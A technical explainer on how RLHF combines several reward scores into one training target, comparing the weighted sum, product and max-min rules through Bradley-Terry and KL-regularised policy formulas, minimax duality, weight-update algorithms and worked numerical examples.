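# Combining several reward scores in RLHF: maximising the minimum, the product or the weighted sum

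## How several reward scores become one training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a number called a reward score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case each answer gets one score, but developers often have several, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, or one for each group of users. Training needs a single target, so developers have to choose a rule for combining the scores into one number. Three rules recur in the literature: add the scores with weights, multiply them, or take the lowest. These rules can favour different answers even when every score runs from 0 to 1.

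### RLHF with one reward score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

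The human data consist of comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that harmlessness, politeness and tone are hard to define by a single correct response. An annotator can still say which of two answers is better.

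To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x, y) for the reward score of an answer. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores split the votes evenly. A lead of one point gives the better answer 73% of them, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out one number, and training adjusts it to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. Only differences enter this formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons alone leave the zero point of a learned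 score open.

The language model that RLHF adjusts is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers to each prompt. It would be natural to choose the policy with the highest average reward score. But the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people who supplied the comparisons, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under this pressure alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Developers therefore charge for the drift. They take the model as it was before RLHF as the reference policy, π₀, measure the distance from it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and maximise

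average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The factor β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference, so the reward score dominates when β is small.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π / π₀), so the whole objective is the average of r − β log(π / π₀). Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r / β) and dividing by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. In terms of this new distribution the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the new distribution. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the new distribution itself:

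π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores are 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the probability when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1. Training only approximates this optimum, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

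Solving the same formula for the reward gives r = β log(π / π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With either method, each answer has a single score that must reflect everything people cared about.

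### Where several scores come from

One reason to use several scores is that an answer has several qualities. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to rank the answers backwards. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank the same two answers on each criterion independently. In its example, the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", and the more complete and better organised answer wins on helpfulness but loses on harmlessness. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, using a language model instead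 of human annotators.

Scores can also differ because people have different preferences. Usually, everyone's comparisons are pooled to fit one reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pooled preference probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group that prefers y₁ to y₂ nine times in ten, and 20% from a group with the opposite preference. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to this probability places y₁ about 1.05 points above y₂, while a model of the smaller group alone would place it 2.2 points below.

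A single reward model already contains a rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not anyone chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on the pooled labels of contractors who do not represent the public optimises an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences.

Pooling can also destroy information. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, imagine a population split into two equal halves and given three alternatives. The alternatives have rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 for one half, and 0, 1/2 and 1 for the other. In the pooled comparisons every pair comes out at exactly 50%, so nothing marks the middle alternative as a compromise. If each half has its own score, multiplying the two scores or taking the lower one selects the middle alternative, at least among policies that always give the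 same answer. Separate scores are not enough on their own, because adding them gives all three alternatives the same total of 1.

Some differences between annotators do not require separate scores. Liu and colleagues describe a family of models that use one reward function for all annotators and multiply the difference in reward by each annotator's reliability factor before applying the logistic function. If the factors are positive, all annotators tend to prefer the same response in each pair, though some do so more consistently than others. This is a reasonable model of carelessness or lack of expertise, but not of two groups who want opposite things.

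The remaining source is an ensemble, which is several reward models trained to estimate the same thing. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Williams used an ensemble as a control. He trained 12 preference models on ordinary feedback that did not separate the principles and combined their scores by the same rules, to check whether any benefit came from splitting preferences into principles or just from having many models.

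The formulas below are the same for all three of these sources, but the reasons for using them differ, so a rule that suits one source may not suit another. When the scores come from different groups, the lowest belongs to the group the answer serves worst, and maximising it is a moral decision. In an ensemble, the lowest score is the most pessimistic of several estimates of the same quantity. Maximising it is a precaution against error, and developers wrong nobody by using the average instead. When the scores measure different qualities, the lowest might be the score for detail on a question that needed a one-word reply, and raising it would make the answer worse.

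### The three rules and a case where they disagree

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the scores of one answer.

The weighted sum is w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with fixed weights that someone has to choose. With equal weights it is the utilitarian rule, so a gain of 0.1 in any score counts the same. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) uses the weighted sum for multi-objective RLHF but notes that it is only one way to combine rewards.

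The product rule, also called Nash welfare, subtracts a baseline from each score and multiplies the results. Many papers, including those by Williams and by Zhong and colleagues, take the n-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean and does not change which answer ranks first.

Under the max-min rule, also called the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, the best answer is the one whose lowest score is highest. Williams expects the rule to be useful when a developer wants a guaranteed minimum on every objective, but warns that it may lead to overly conservative policies.

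Now take three candidate answers to one prompt, with two scores that both run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | First score | Second score | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | **1.25** | 0.285 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | **0.350** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.308 | **0.55** |

The sum is highest for A, the product for B and the minimum for C. From A to B, the first score falls by 0.25 and the second rises by 0.20, so the sum falls. The product rises because it depends on proportional changes, and the first score falls by about 26% while the second rises by 67%. From B to C, the first score falls by 20% and the second rises by only 10%, so the product falls. The sum falls too. The minimum rises because the second score is the lower one in both answers, so the fall in the first doesn't affect it.

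Using equal weights is also a choice. If the first score has a weight of one third and the second has a weight of two thirds, B has the highest weighted sum.

In training, the combined score replaces the single r in the formula for the optimal policy. Because of the KL penalty, the answer with the highest combined score becomes more likely but not certain. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy answers with A 44% of the time when the target is the average of the two scores, 25% when it is their geometric mean, and 5% when it is the lower score.

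Each of the three answers is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available answer raises one score without lowering the other. A fourth answer, D, with scores of 0.65 and 0.45, would not be Pareto-optimal because B is better on both scores, and none of the three rules would choose it. The rules disagree only about answers that trade one score against the other, and the scores alone don't determine which trade is right.

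The choice of baseline can change which answer the product and the minimum pick. The table counts both scores from zero, but one could instead count gains over the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy scores 0.50 on the first quality and 0 on the second. The gains are then 0.45 and 0.30 for A, 0.20 and 0.50 for B, and 0.06 and 0.55 for C. Their products are 0.135, 0.100 and 0.033, and the lowest gains are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.06, so the product and the minimum both now pick A. The sum falls by 0.50 for every answer and still picks A, so moving one zero point has made the three rules agree. This dependence is awkward for scores learned from comparisons, because the comparisons do not fix the zero point. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and remark that a different constant may lead to a different best policy.

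So far the rules have compared single answers, but a policy produces many answers to many prompts. A policy's value vector lists its average on each reward score, just as a row of the table lists the scores of one answer. A policy that always answers with B has the value vector (0.70, 0.50). One that answers with A half the time and with C half the time has (0.755, 0.425). The three rules apply to value vectors in the same way as to the scores of an answer. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy raises one entry of its value vector without lowering another.

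The KL penalty can also be included at this stage. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) subtracts the same penalty from every entry of the vector. This is equivalent to combining the entries first and subtracting the penalty once if the rule is max-min or a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. It is not equivalent for the product, because subtracting a common amount from every factor changes their proportions.

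Developers can combine the scores of each answer and then average the results, as in Williams's formulas, or average each score first and then combine the entries of the resulting value vector, as Zhong and colleagues do. Under the product and max-min rules, the two orders can lead to different policies.

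## The mathematics that links the three rules

### One family of averages

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are members of one family. For a value vector v = (v₁, …, vₙ) with positive entries, the power mean with parameter p is

M_p(v) = [(v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the equal-weight sum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the product. As p falls towards −∞, the power mean approaches the minimum. To see why, let m be the lowest entry and factor it out of the bracket. Each term inside becomes (vᵢ/m)ᵖ, which lies between 0 and 1 when p is negative, and the term for the lowest entry equals 1. The bracket therefore lies between 1/n and 1, so the power mean lies between m and n^(1/|p|)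 · m. With two scores and p = −10, it is at most 7.2% above the minimum.

Zhong and colleagues use this family to combine the values that a policy has for different groups. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies a version to different qualities of an answer, with an importance weight on each term of the sum. Those weights lose their effect as p falls, because the limit is the plain minimum for any positive weights. A developer who wants max-min to treat one score as more important has to rescale the score itself.

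The power mean never rises when p falls, so for any value vector

mean ≥ geometric mean ≥ minimum.

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The second holds because the product of n numbers that are all at least m is at least mⁿ. Both are strict unless all the entries are equal. For answer B in the earlier table, with scores of 0.70 and 0.50, the three averages are 0.60, 0.592 and 0.50.

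Intermediate values of p give intermediate rules. Among the three answers in that table, A has the highest power mean when p is above about 0.7, B when p is between about −5 and 0.7, and C when p is lower still. Moving from the product towards the minimum therefore leaves B as the top answer until p falls to about −5.

The three averages are equal when all the entries of a value vector are equal, but the rules can still choose different policies. A policy with the value vector (0.55, 0.55) scores 0.55 on all three averages. A policy that always answers with B has a mean of 0.60, a geometric mean of 0.592 and a minimum of 0.50, so the sum and the product rank it higher, while max-min ranks the balanced policy higher. The rules choose the same policy only if it beats every alternative under all three, and the next section gives conditions for this.

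### How each rule weighs a small gain

Training changes a policy in small steps, so each score's influence depends on how much the combined score changes when that score rises slightly. For the power mean, this rate is proportional to vᵢ^(p−1). At p = 1 it is the same for every score. At p = 0 it is proportional to 1/vᵢ, so under the product rule a score that is half as far above its baseline has twice the influence. As p falls further, influence shifts towards the lowest score, which has all of it as p approaches −∞.

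The minimum itself has no unique rate of change when two scores tie for lowest, because raising only one of them leaves the minimum where it was. This kink causes trouble in training, and a soft minimum removes it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine people's scores with the log-mean-exp family,

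S_α(r) = (1/α) · log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)) / n].

The soft minimum formula approaches the mean of the scores as its parameter α goes to 0, the minimum as α goes to −∞ and the maximum as α goes to +∞, so only negative values of α give a soft minimum. The weight on score i is exp(αrᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the scores. This is the softmax function, which gives every score some weight. The soft minimum lies above the true minimum by at most log(n)/|α|, which is 0.069 for two scores and α = −10.

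The table compares the weights for a policy with the value vector (0.70, 0.50), scaled so that they add up to one.

| Rule | Weight is proportional to | First score (0.70) | Second score (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | a constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 1 / gain | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 1 / gain² | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Soft minimum, α = −10 | exp(−10 × score) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
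| Minimum | all on the lowest | 0 | 1 |

The two families are closely related, since S_α(r) is the logarithm of the power mean, with p = α, of the numbers exp(r₁), …, exp(rₙ). But the same parameter value can give different rules in each family. For example, zero gives the product for the power means and the mean for S_α. Park and colleagues point out that their family satisfies translation independence, while the rules of Zhong and colleagues satisfy scale independence. Adding one constant to all the scores raises S_α by that constant and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Multiplying all the scores by one positive factor multiplies their power mean by that factor, which also preserves the ranking. However, comparisons determine each score only up to its own additive constant, and neither property covers a separate shift for each score.

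### What randomised policies make possible

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the first scoring (1, 0) and the second (0, 2), with baselines of zero and no KL penalty for now. The two policies that always give the same answer both have a lowest score of 0 and a product of 0, so max-min and the product rule rank them equally. A policy that gives the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p has the value vector (p, 2(1 − p)), and the three rules can be compared by which p maximises each objective.

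- The max-min rule raises the lower entry until the two are equal. Solving p = 2(1 − p) gives p = 2/3, and both averages are 2/3.
- The product is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The value vector is (1/2, 1).
- The equal-weight sum is 2 − p, which is highest at p = 0. The value vector is (0, 2).

If a developer mixes two policies by tossing a coin before each answer, the value vector of the mixture lies on the line segment between the two original vectors. The set of achievable value vectors is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set stays convex under a cap on the KL divergence. If two policies both satisfy KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ κ, so does any mixture of them, because KL divergence is convex.

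Convexity depends on allowing the policy to be random. Zhong and colleagues restrict their analysis of reward-based rules to deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. Their guarantees compare the learned policy with the best deterministic one. For the single prompt above, this restriction excludes the best mixtures under max-min (p = 2/3) and the product rule (p = 1/2), but not the best policy under the equal-weight sum (p = 0). The restriction matters less with many similar prompts, because a deterministic policy can give the first answer to two thirds of them and the second to the rest.

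### The max-min policy as a weighted-sum policy

Write Vᵢ(π) for the i-th entry of a policy's value vector, and let w = (w₁, …, wₙ) be non-negative weights that add up to one. When the set of value vectors is convex,

max over π of minᵢ Vᵢ(π) = min over w of [max over π of w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)].

The left side is the highest minimum score that any policy can achieve. Each set of weights has a highest weighted sum that any policy can achieve, and the right side is the smallest of these sums. The equation is a case of the minimax theorem and has a short geometric proof.

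Let c be the highest minimum score that any policy can achieve. No achievable value vector has all its entries above c, so the set of achievable vectors does not overlap the set of vectors with all entries above c. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary separates them (a line for two scores, a plane for three). The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives a set of weights, w\*. None of them can be negative, because the second set extends upwards without limit in every entry, and dividing them by their total makes them add up to one. With these weights, every achievable vector has a weighted sum of at most c. The max-min policy has no entry below c, so its weighted sum is at least c. Its weighted sum is therefore exactly c, and no other policy has a higher weighted sum.

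So the max-min policy also maximises a weighted sum, with weights w\*. Only scores that tie for lowest under the max-min policy can have positive weight. This follows from the last step of the proof, because if several numbers are all at least c and their weighted average is exactly c, then every number with positive weight equals c.

When each reward is averaged over a policy's answers, there are always weights that make the max-min policy one of those that maximise the weighted sum, though weights chosen in advance will usually miss it. Xiong and Singh's statement that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one" is therefore too strong for such averages.

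The policy that maximises the minimum may not be the only one that maximises the weighted sum at w\*. In the two-answer example, w\* is (2/3, 1/3), and both answers and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 2/3. With slightly more weight on the first score, the best policy always gives the first answer, and with slightly less it always gives the second. A developer who trained policies at many different weights would see the policy jump from one answer to the other, and would probably never see the mixture with p = 2/3.

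### Finding the weights

A KL penalty removes these ties because the penalised problem has exactly one solution for any fixed weights. With the penalty, each entry of the value vector becomes Vᵢ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The proof above still works, because mixing two policies gives every entry at least the average of its values under the two policies.

The penalty also makes the weights easier to find. For fixed weights, the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section gives both the best policy and the value it achieves, which is β log Z(x) averaged over prompts. The right-hand side of the minimax equation then becomes the minimum over w of

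D(w) = β · E_x log E_π₀ exp[(w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β],

where E_x averages over prompts and E_π₀ over the reference policy's answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive a function of this form for a related problem, in which the policy maximises one reward while each safety score has to beat the reference policy's average by a set margin. There the weights are multipliers on the safety constraints and need not add up to one.

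D is convex because it is the maximum, over all policies, of the penalised weighted sum, which is linear in w for any fixed policy. Its slope in the direction of wᵢ is the average score Vᵢ under the best policy for those weights. Moving a little weight from a score with a high average to one with a lower average therefore reduces D. At the minimum, all scores with positive weight have the same average, and the others have averages at least as high. The curvature is the covariance of the scores divided by β, so the minimising weights are unique unless some combination of the scores is the same for every answer to a prompt.

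None of this requires training a policy. Huang and colleagues sample several answers per prompt from the reference policy, score them once, use the scores to estimate the function, and minimise that estimate. One of their illustrations uses 128 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a sample average, but they report that it settles quickly as the number of answers grows. The function should be harder to estimate when β is small, because the exponential then gives nearly all the weight to the few best answers in the sample.

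In the two-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The best policy for weights (w₁, 1 − w₁) then gives the first answer with probability σ((3w₁ − 2)/β). At β = 0.1, this is 12% for w₁ = 0.60, 67% for w₁ = 0.69 and 92% for w₁ = 0.75. The probability now rises steeply instead of jumping, so tuning the weights by hand is still delicate. D is smallest at w₁ = (2 + β log 2)/3, which is about 0.690 for β = 0.1, and there the policy gives the first answer exactly two thirds of the time.

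### The claim that all the weight falls on one score

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues apply their method to max-min RLHF. They write the problem in the minimax form above and claim that the optimal solution always gives all the weight to a single reward. If so, a developer could compute D for each reward alone, pick the reward with the smallest value and train only on that reward.

The claim fails when two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. With all the weight on either score, D is log[(e + 1)/2], or about 0.62. D reaches its minimum at equal weights, where it is log(e^0.5), or exactly 0.5.

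Training on one score would also give a bad policy. The policy would choose that score's preferred answer 73% of the time, so the other score would average 0.27, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.11 would reduce the max-min objective to 0.16. The reference policy's lowest average score is 0.50 and it has no KL penalty, so the max-min solution here is to leave it unchanged.

The error probably comes from the order in which the policy and the weights are chosen. For a fixed policy, the weighted sum is smallest when all the weight is on that policy's lowest score. But D uses the best policy for each choice of weights, so the policy changes with the weights. A convex function on the set of weights can have its minimum at a corner, where one score has all the weight, or anywhere else.

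The slope of D shows when the optimal weights are at a corner, with all the weight on one score. This happens exactly when that score's average is still the lowest, or tied for lowest, after the policy has trained on it alone. In the example with answers (1, 0) and (0, 2) and an even reference policy, the optimal weight on the first score rises with β and reaches 1 when β is about 1.44. At β = 2, a policy trained on the first score alone gives the first answer only 62% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. The average scores are then 0.62 and 0.76, so the first is still lower and all the weight belongs on it.

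Huang and colleagues leave max-min RLHF to future work, and their results on safety constraints do not depend on the claim. Their method works for max-min if one minimises D over all the weights, not just the corners.

### The product as a weighted sum

The product rule has a similar link to the weighted sum. Let gᵢ be the gain of score i over its baseline, and suppose the policy π\* has the highest product of gains, g₁\* · … · gₙ\*, with all the gains positive. It then also has the highest sum of logarithms. Now mix in a small share ε of any other policy, with gains g₁, …, gₙ. The sum of logarithms changes by approximately

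ε · [(g₁ − g₁\*)/g₁\* + … + (gₙ − gₙ\*)/gₙ\*].

The bracket cannot be positive for any policy, because a small enough ε would then improve on π\*, which is impossible. So π\* maximises the weighted sum in which score i has the weight 1/gᵢ\*. For any change of policy from π\*, the percentage rises in some gains add up to no more than the percentage falls in the others.

The overall size of these weights doesn't affect the best policy under a cap on KL divergence, but it does under a KL penalty, where doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. The max-min weights always add up to one, whereas the sum of the weights 1/gᵢ\* depends on the gains, so the result for the product is simpler to state with a cap.

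In the two-answer example, the product rule gives p = 1/2 and gains of 1/2 and 1. The weights are 2 and 1, which scale to (2/3, 1/3). The max-min rule has the same weights, although it chooses a different mixture. The weights match because every useful value vector lies on a single straight line, and all points on that line have the same weighted sum under these weights.

Adding a third answer, scoring (0.6, 1.2), makes the weights for the product and max-min rules differ. The product rule always gives the third answer. Its weights are 1/0.6 and 1/1.2, which again scale to (2/3, 1/3). At these weights, the third answer has a weighted sum of 0.80, against 0.67 for each of the others. The max-min rule gives the third answer 62.5% of the time and the first answer otherwise, so both scores average 0.75. The max-min weights are (3/4, 1/4). The equal-weight sum still chooses the second answer,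 with a total of 2 against 1.8 for the third.

The same argument covers every power mean with p ≤ 1, with weights proportional to the gains raised to the power p − 1. For policy-level averages, choosing between the three rules therefore means choosing how to set the weights. The developer sets them before training in a weighted sum, but under the product or max-min they depend on which policies are achievable, so changing the prompts or the reference policy can change them.

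### Why one reward cannot reproduce the max-min ranking

A theorem from reinforcement learning seems to contradict the result for max-min. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can express an objective that combines several rewards only if that objective is a linear weighting of them. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, which are the prompt and the answer for a language model that answers once. Max-min is not a linear weighting, except in the degenerate case where one reward has the lowest average under every policy.

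The two results are compatible. In their theorem, Skalse and Abate count a single reward as "expressing" the original objective only if it ranks all policies in the same order, whereas the minimax result concerns only the top-ranked policy.

In the two-answer example, max-min ranks p = 2/3 above both p = 0 and p = 1. No single reward can do this, because its average is a straight-line function of p. A single reward makes p = 2/3 optimal only if it gives both answers the same score, as the weighted sum with weights (2/3, 1/3) does, and then all policies are equally good.

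A KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, but the weighted sum can still rank other policies differently from the max-min objective. For example, one policy might give the first answer half the time and another 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the max-min objective after the penalty is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.38 for the second. With the optimal weights of about (0.690, 0.310), the weighted sum after the same penalty is 0.655 for the first and 0.657 for the second, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

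Skalse and Abate chose the stricter definition because reinforcement learning seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. This concern also applies to language models, because if training on the weighted sum stops early, a higher combined reward does not guarantee a higher lowest score. A developer who has found w\* can use it for training, but should compare the resulting models by their lowest average.

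### Algorithms that update the weights

The simplest way to train for max-min is to find the score with the lowest average, train on it, and repeat. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the first score starts lowest, averaging 0.5 while the second averages 1. Training fully on the first score produces a policy that almost always gives the first answer. The second score is then lowest, and training fully on it produces a policy that almost never gives the first answer. The procedure alternates between these two policies and never reaches the balanced one.

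Shorter training steps make the swings smaller but don't remove their cause. Just below p = 2/3, the first score is lowest and training raises p. Just above it, the second score is lowest and training lowers p, so with a fixed step size p keeps jumping across the solution. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025) show this pattern in a small numerical example with two objectives in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*. They minimise the highest of several costs, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. They also note that following only the worst objective discards information from the others, which slows convergence.

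The remedy is to give every score a weight and change the weights gradually. Suppose one starts from equal weights, finds the best policy for them, and then raises w₁ by 0.05 times the amount by which the second average exceeds the first. In the same example, this happens:

| Round | Weight on the first score | Probability of the first answer | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.01 and 1.99 |
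| 2 | 0.599 | 0.116 | 0.12 and 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.610 | 0.61 and 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.669 | 0.67 and 0.66 |

Each round takes a step downhill on D. The steps shrink as the averages approach each other, so the policy settles instead of jumping across the solution. However, raising the step-size factor from 0.05 to above 0.1 makes the weights overshoot near the solution and keep swinging. This threshold is lower when β is smaller, because D is then more sharply curved.

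For a language model, finding the best policy in every round would require a full training run. A common shortcut alternates small updates of the policy with small updates of the weights, but Huang and colleagues warn that this may not converge even when the underlying problem is convex. Their own two-stage method first finds the weights from stored scores, then trains the policy once. They estimate that this cuts running time by at least 25% compared with earlier constrained methods, though the comparison relies partly on times that other researchers reported for different hardware.

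Xiong and Singh keep the rounds but make each one cheap. They use the fact that the best policy for a weighted sum is a weighted geometric mean of the best policies for the separate scores:

π_w(y | x) is proportional to π₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y | x)^wₙ.

When the weights add up to one, this follows from the formula for the optimal policy, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. A developer can train one policy per score and then combine their probabilities for any weights without further training.

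Xiong and Singh's algorithm treats the combined score as a target, such as every entry of the value vector being at least c. Each round, it solves a weighted-sum problem, averages the value vectors found so far, and sets the next weights from the direction between this average and the nearest point that meets the target. The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds. In the analysis with a fixed set of comparisons, the error from stopping after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and a second error depends on the amount and coverage of the data. For max-min, the developer also has to guess c. They prove that if the guess differs from the best achievable lowest value by δ, the solution's lowest value falls short of the best by at most (√n + 1) · δ, where n is the number of scores. Their practical version runs for seven rounds and averages the weights instead of the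 value vectors, which they find more stable.

Park, Vlaski and Hanzo update the weights and the model together. Their method starts from equal weights, raises the weight of any objective whose loss is above the average, and adds a penalty on differences between the losses. They prove that if the method converges on convex objectives, it converges to a min-max solution with equal losses. In synthetic problems with 100 parameters, the number of steps grew much more slowly with the number of objectives than when they followed only the worst objective. However, the method pushes all the losses to be equal, while a max-min solution equalises only the scores with positive weight. If one score is easy to satisfy and stays above the others at the optimum, forcing it to equal them would lower it without raising them.

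## When the three rules choose the same policy

The best policy under the product or max-min rule also maximises some weighted sum, but the weights usually differ between the two rules and are seldom equal across rewards. The three rules agree when one policy is among the best under all of them. A simple condition guarantees this for single answers as well as policies, so "option" below means either. This section assumes that any limit on KL divergence is a cap, which only removes some policies from the comparison.

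### Equal gains at the highest sum

Let g₁, …, gₙ be an option's gains over the baselines, and let w₁, …, wₙ be positive weights. Under the product rule, only options without negative gains compete, because two losses would multiply to a positive number. Suppose one option has the highest weighted sum and its weighted gains all equal the same positive number c. Then every competing option satisfies

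minᵢ wᵢgᵢ ≤ (w₁g₁ · … · wₙgₙ)^(1/n) ≤ (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)/n ≤ c.

The first two steps hold because the minimum is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the mean. The last step holds because the highest weighted sum is nc. For the option with equal weighted gains, all three quantities equal c, so no other option has a higher minimum or product of weighted gains. This option also has the highest unweighted product, because the weights multiply every option's product by the same factor.

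The proof doesn't use convexity, so it works for a list of three answers as well as for a set of randomised policies. Another option can match the winner on the product or the minimum only if all its weighted gains also equal c. The sum allows more ties: in Zhong and colleagues' example, the compromise ties with both extremes.

With equal weights, the three rules choose the same option when the one with the highest sum has equal gains. Answer A in the earlier table has the highest sum, but its scores of 0.95 and 0.30 are unequal. Moving the baseline of the first score from 0 to 0.65 makes the gains 0.30 and 0.30 for A, 0.05 and 0.50 for B, and −0.09 and 0.55 for C. Every sum falls by 0.65, so A still has the highest sum, and because its gains are now equal, it also has the highest product and the highest minimum.

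### Rescaling by the product's solution

Unequal weights amount to a change of units, since multiplying a score by wᵢ is the same as measuring it in units of 1/wᵢ. When the set of achievable value vectors is convex, some choice of units always makes the three rules agree. Let g₁\*, …, gₙ\* be the gains of the policy with the highest product, all of them positive. The previous section showed that no other policy can have percentage gains that outweigh its percentage losses. In other words, every policy satisfies

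g₁/g₁\* + … + gₙ/gₙ\* ≤ n.

If we divide each score's gain by its value under the policy that maximises the product, that policy has a gain of 1 on each of the n scores, for a total of n. No policy has a higher total, so this one also maximises the sum. It maximises the minimum too, because a policy with every gain above 1 would have a total above n.

With baselines of zero, the product selects B from answers A, B and C. Dividing each answer's scores by B's scores, 0.70 and 0.50, gives (1.36, 0.60) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0.80, 1.10) for C. The sums are 1.96 for A, 2 for B and 1.90 for C. No mixture of the three has a higher sum than B, because a mixture's sum is a weighted average of their sums.

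Without convexity, the policy with the highest product still maximises the lowest rescaled gain, but it may not maximise the sum of rescaled gains. It maximises the lowest gain because any option with every rescaled gain above 1 would have a product above the highest product, which is impossible. To see how it can fail to maximise the sum, suppose a developer allows only deterministic policies and has three answers, scoring (1, 0.2), (0.2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third has the highest product, 0.25 against 0.20, but after dividing all scores by 0.5, its total is 2 while the others have 2.4. Allowing randomisation makes the set convex, and the policy with the highest product then maximises the rescaled sum too. The third answer no longer has the highest product, because randomising equally between the first two gives (0.6, 0.6), which is better on both scores.

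Changing a score's units never alters how the product ranks policies, but it can alter the ranking under the other two rules. If rescaling makes all three rules agree, they must therefore agree on the product's choice. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy with the value vector (0.5, 0.5) and one with (0.75, 0.375). Max-min favours the first policy, while the product and the equal-weight sum favour the second. Multiplying each policy's second score by four turns the vectors into (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5). Max-min and the product then favour the second policy, while the equal-weight sum favours the first.

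The inequality above also limits how much any one score can lose under the product rule. If no gain is negative, no term of the sum can exceed n, so the product's policy gives each score at least 1/n of the gain it would have under any other policy, including one trained on that score alone. Mandal and Gan prove the inequality for tasks with many steps and use it to compare the product's policy with the max-min policy. They also show that the bound is tight. In a version of their example, one answer scores (0.0001, 1) and another scores (0.01, 0.01). The max-min policy always gives the second answer. The product's policy gives each answer half the time, which raises the average second score to 0.505 but cuts the average first score to 0.00505, just over half its max-min value.

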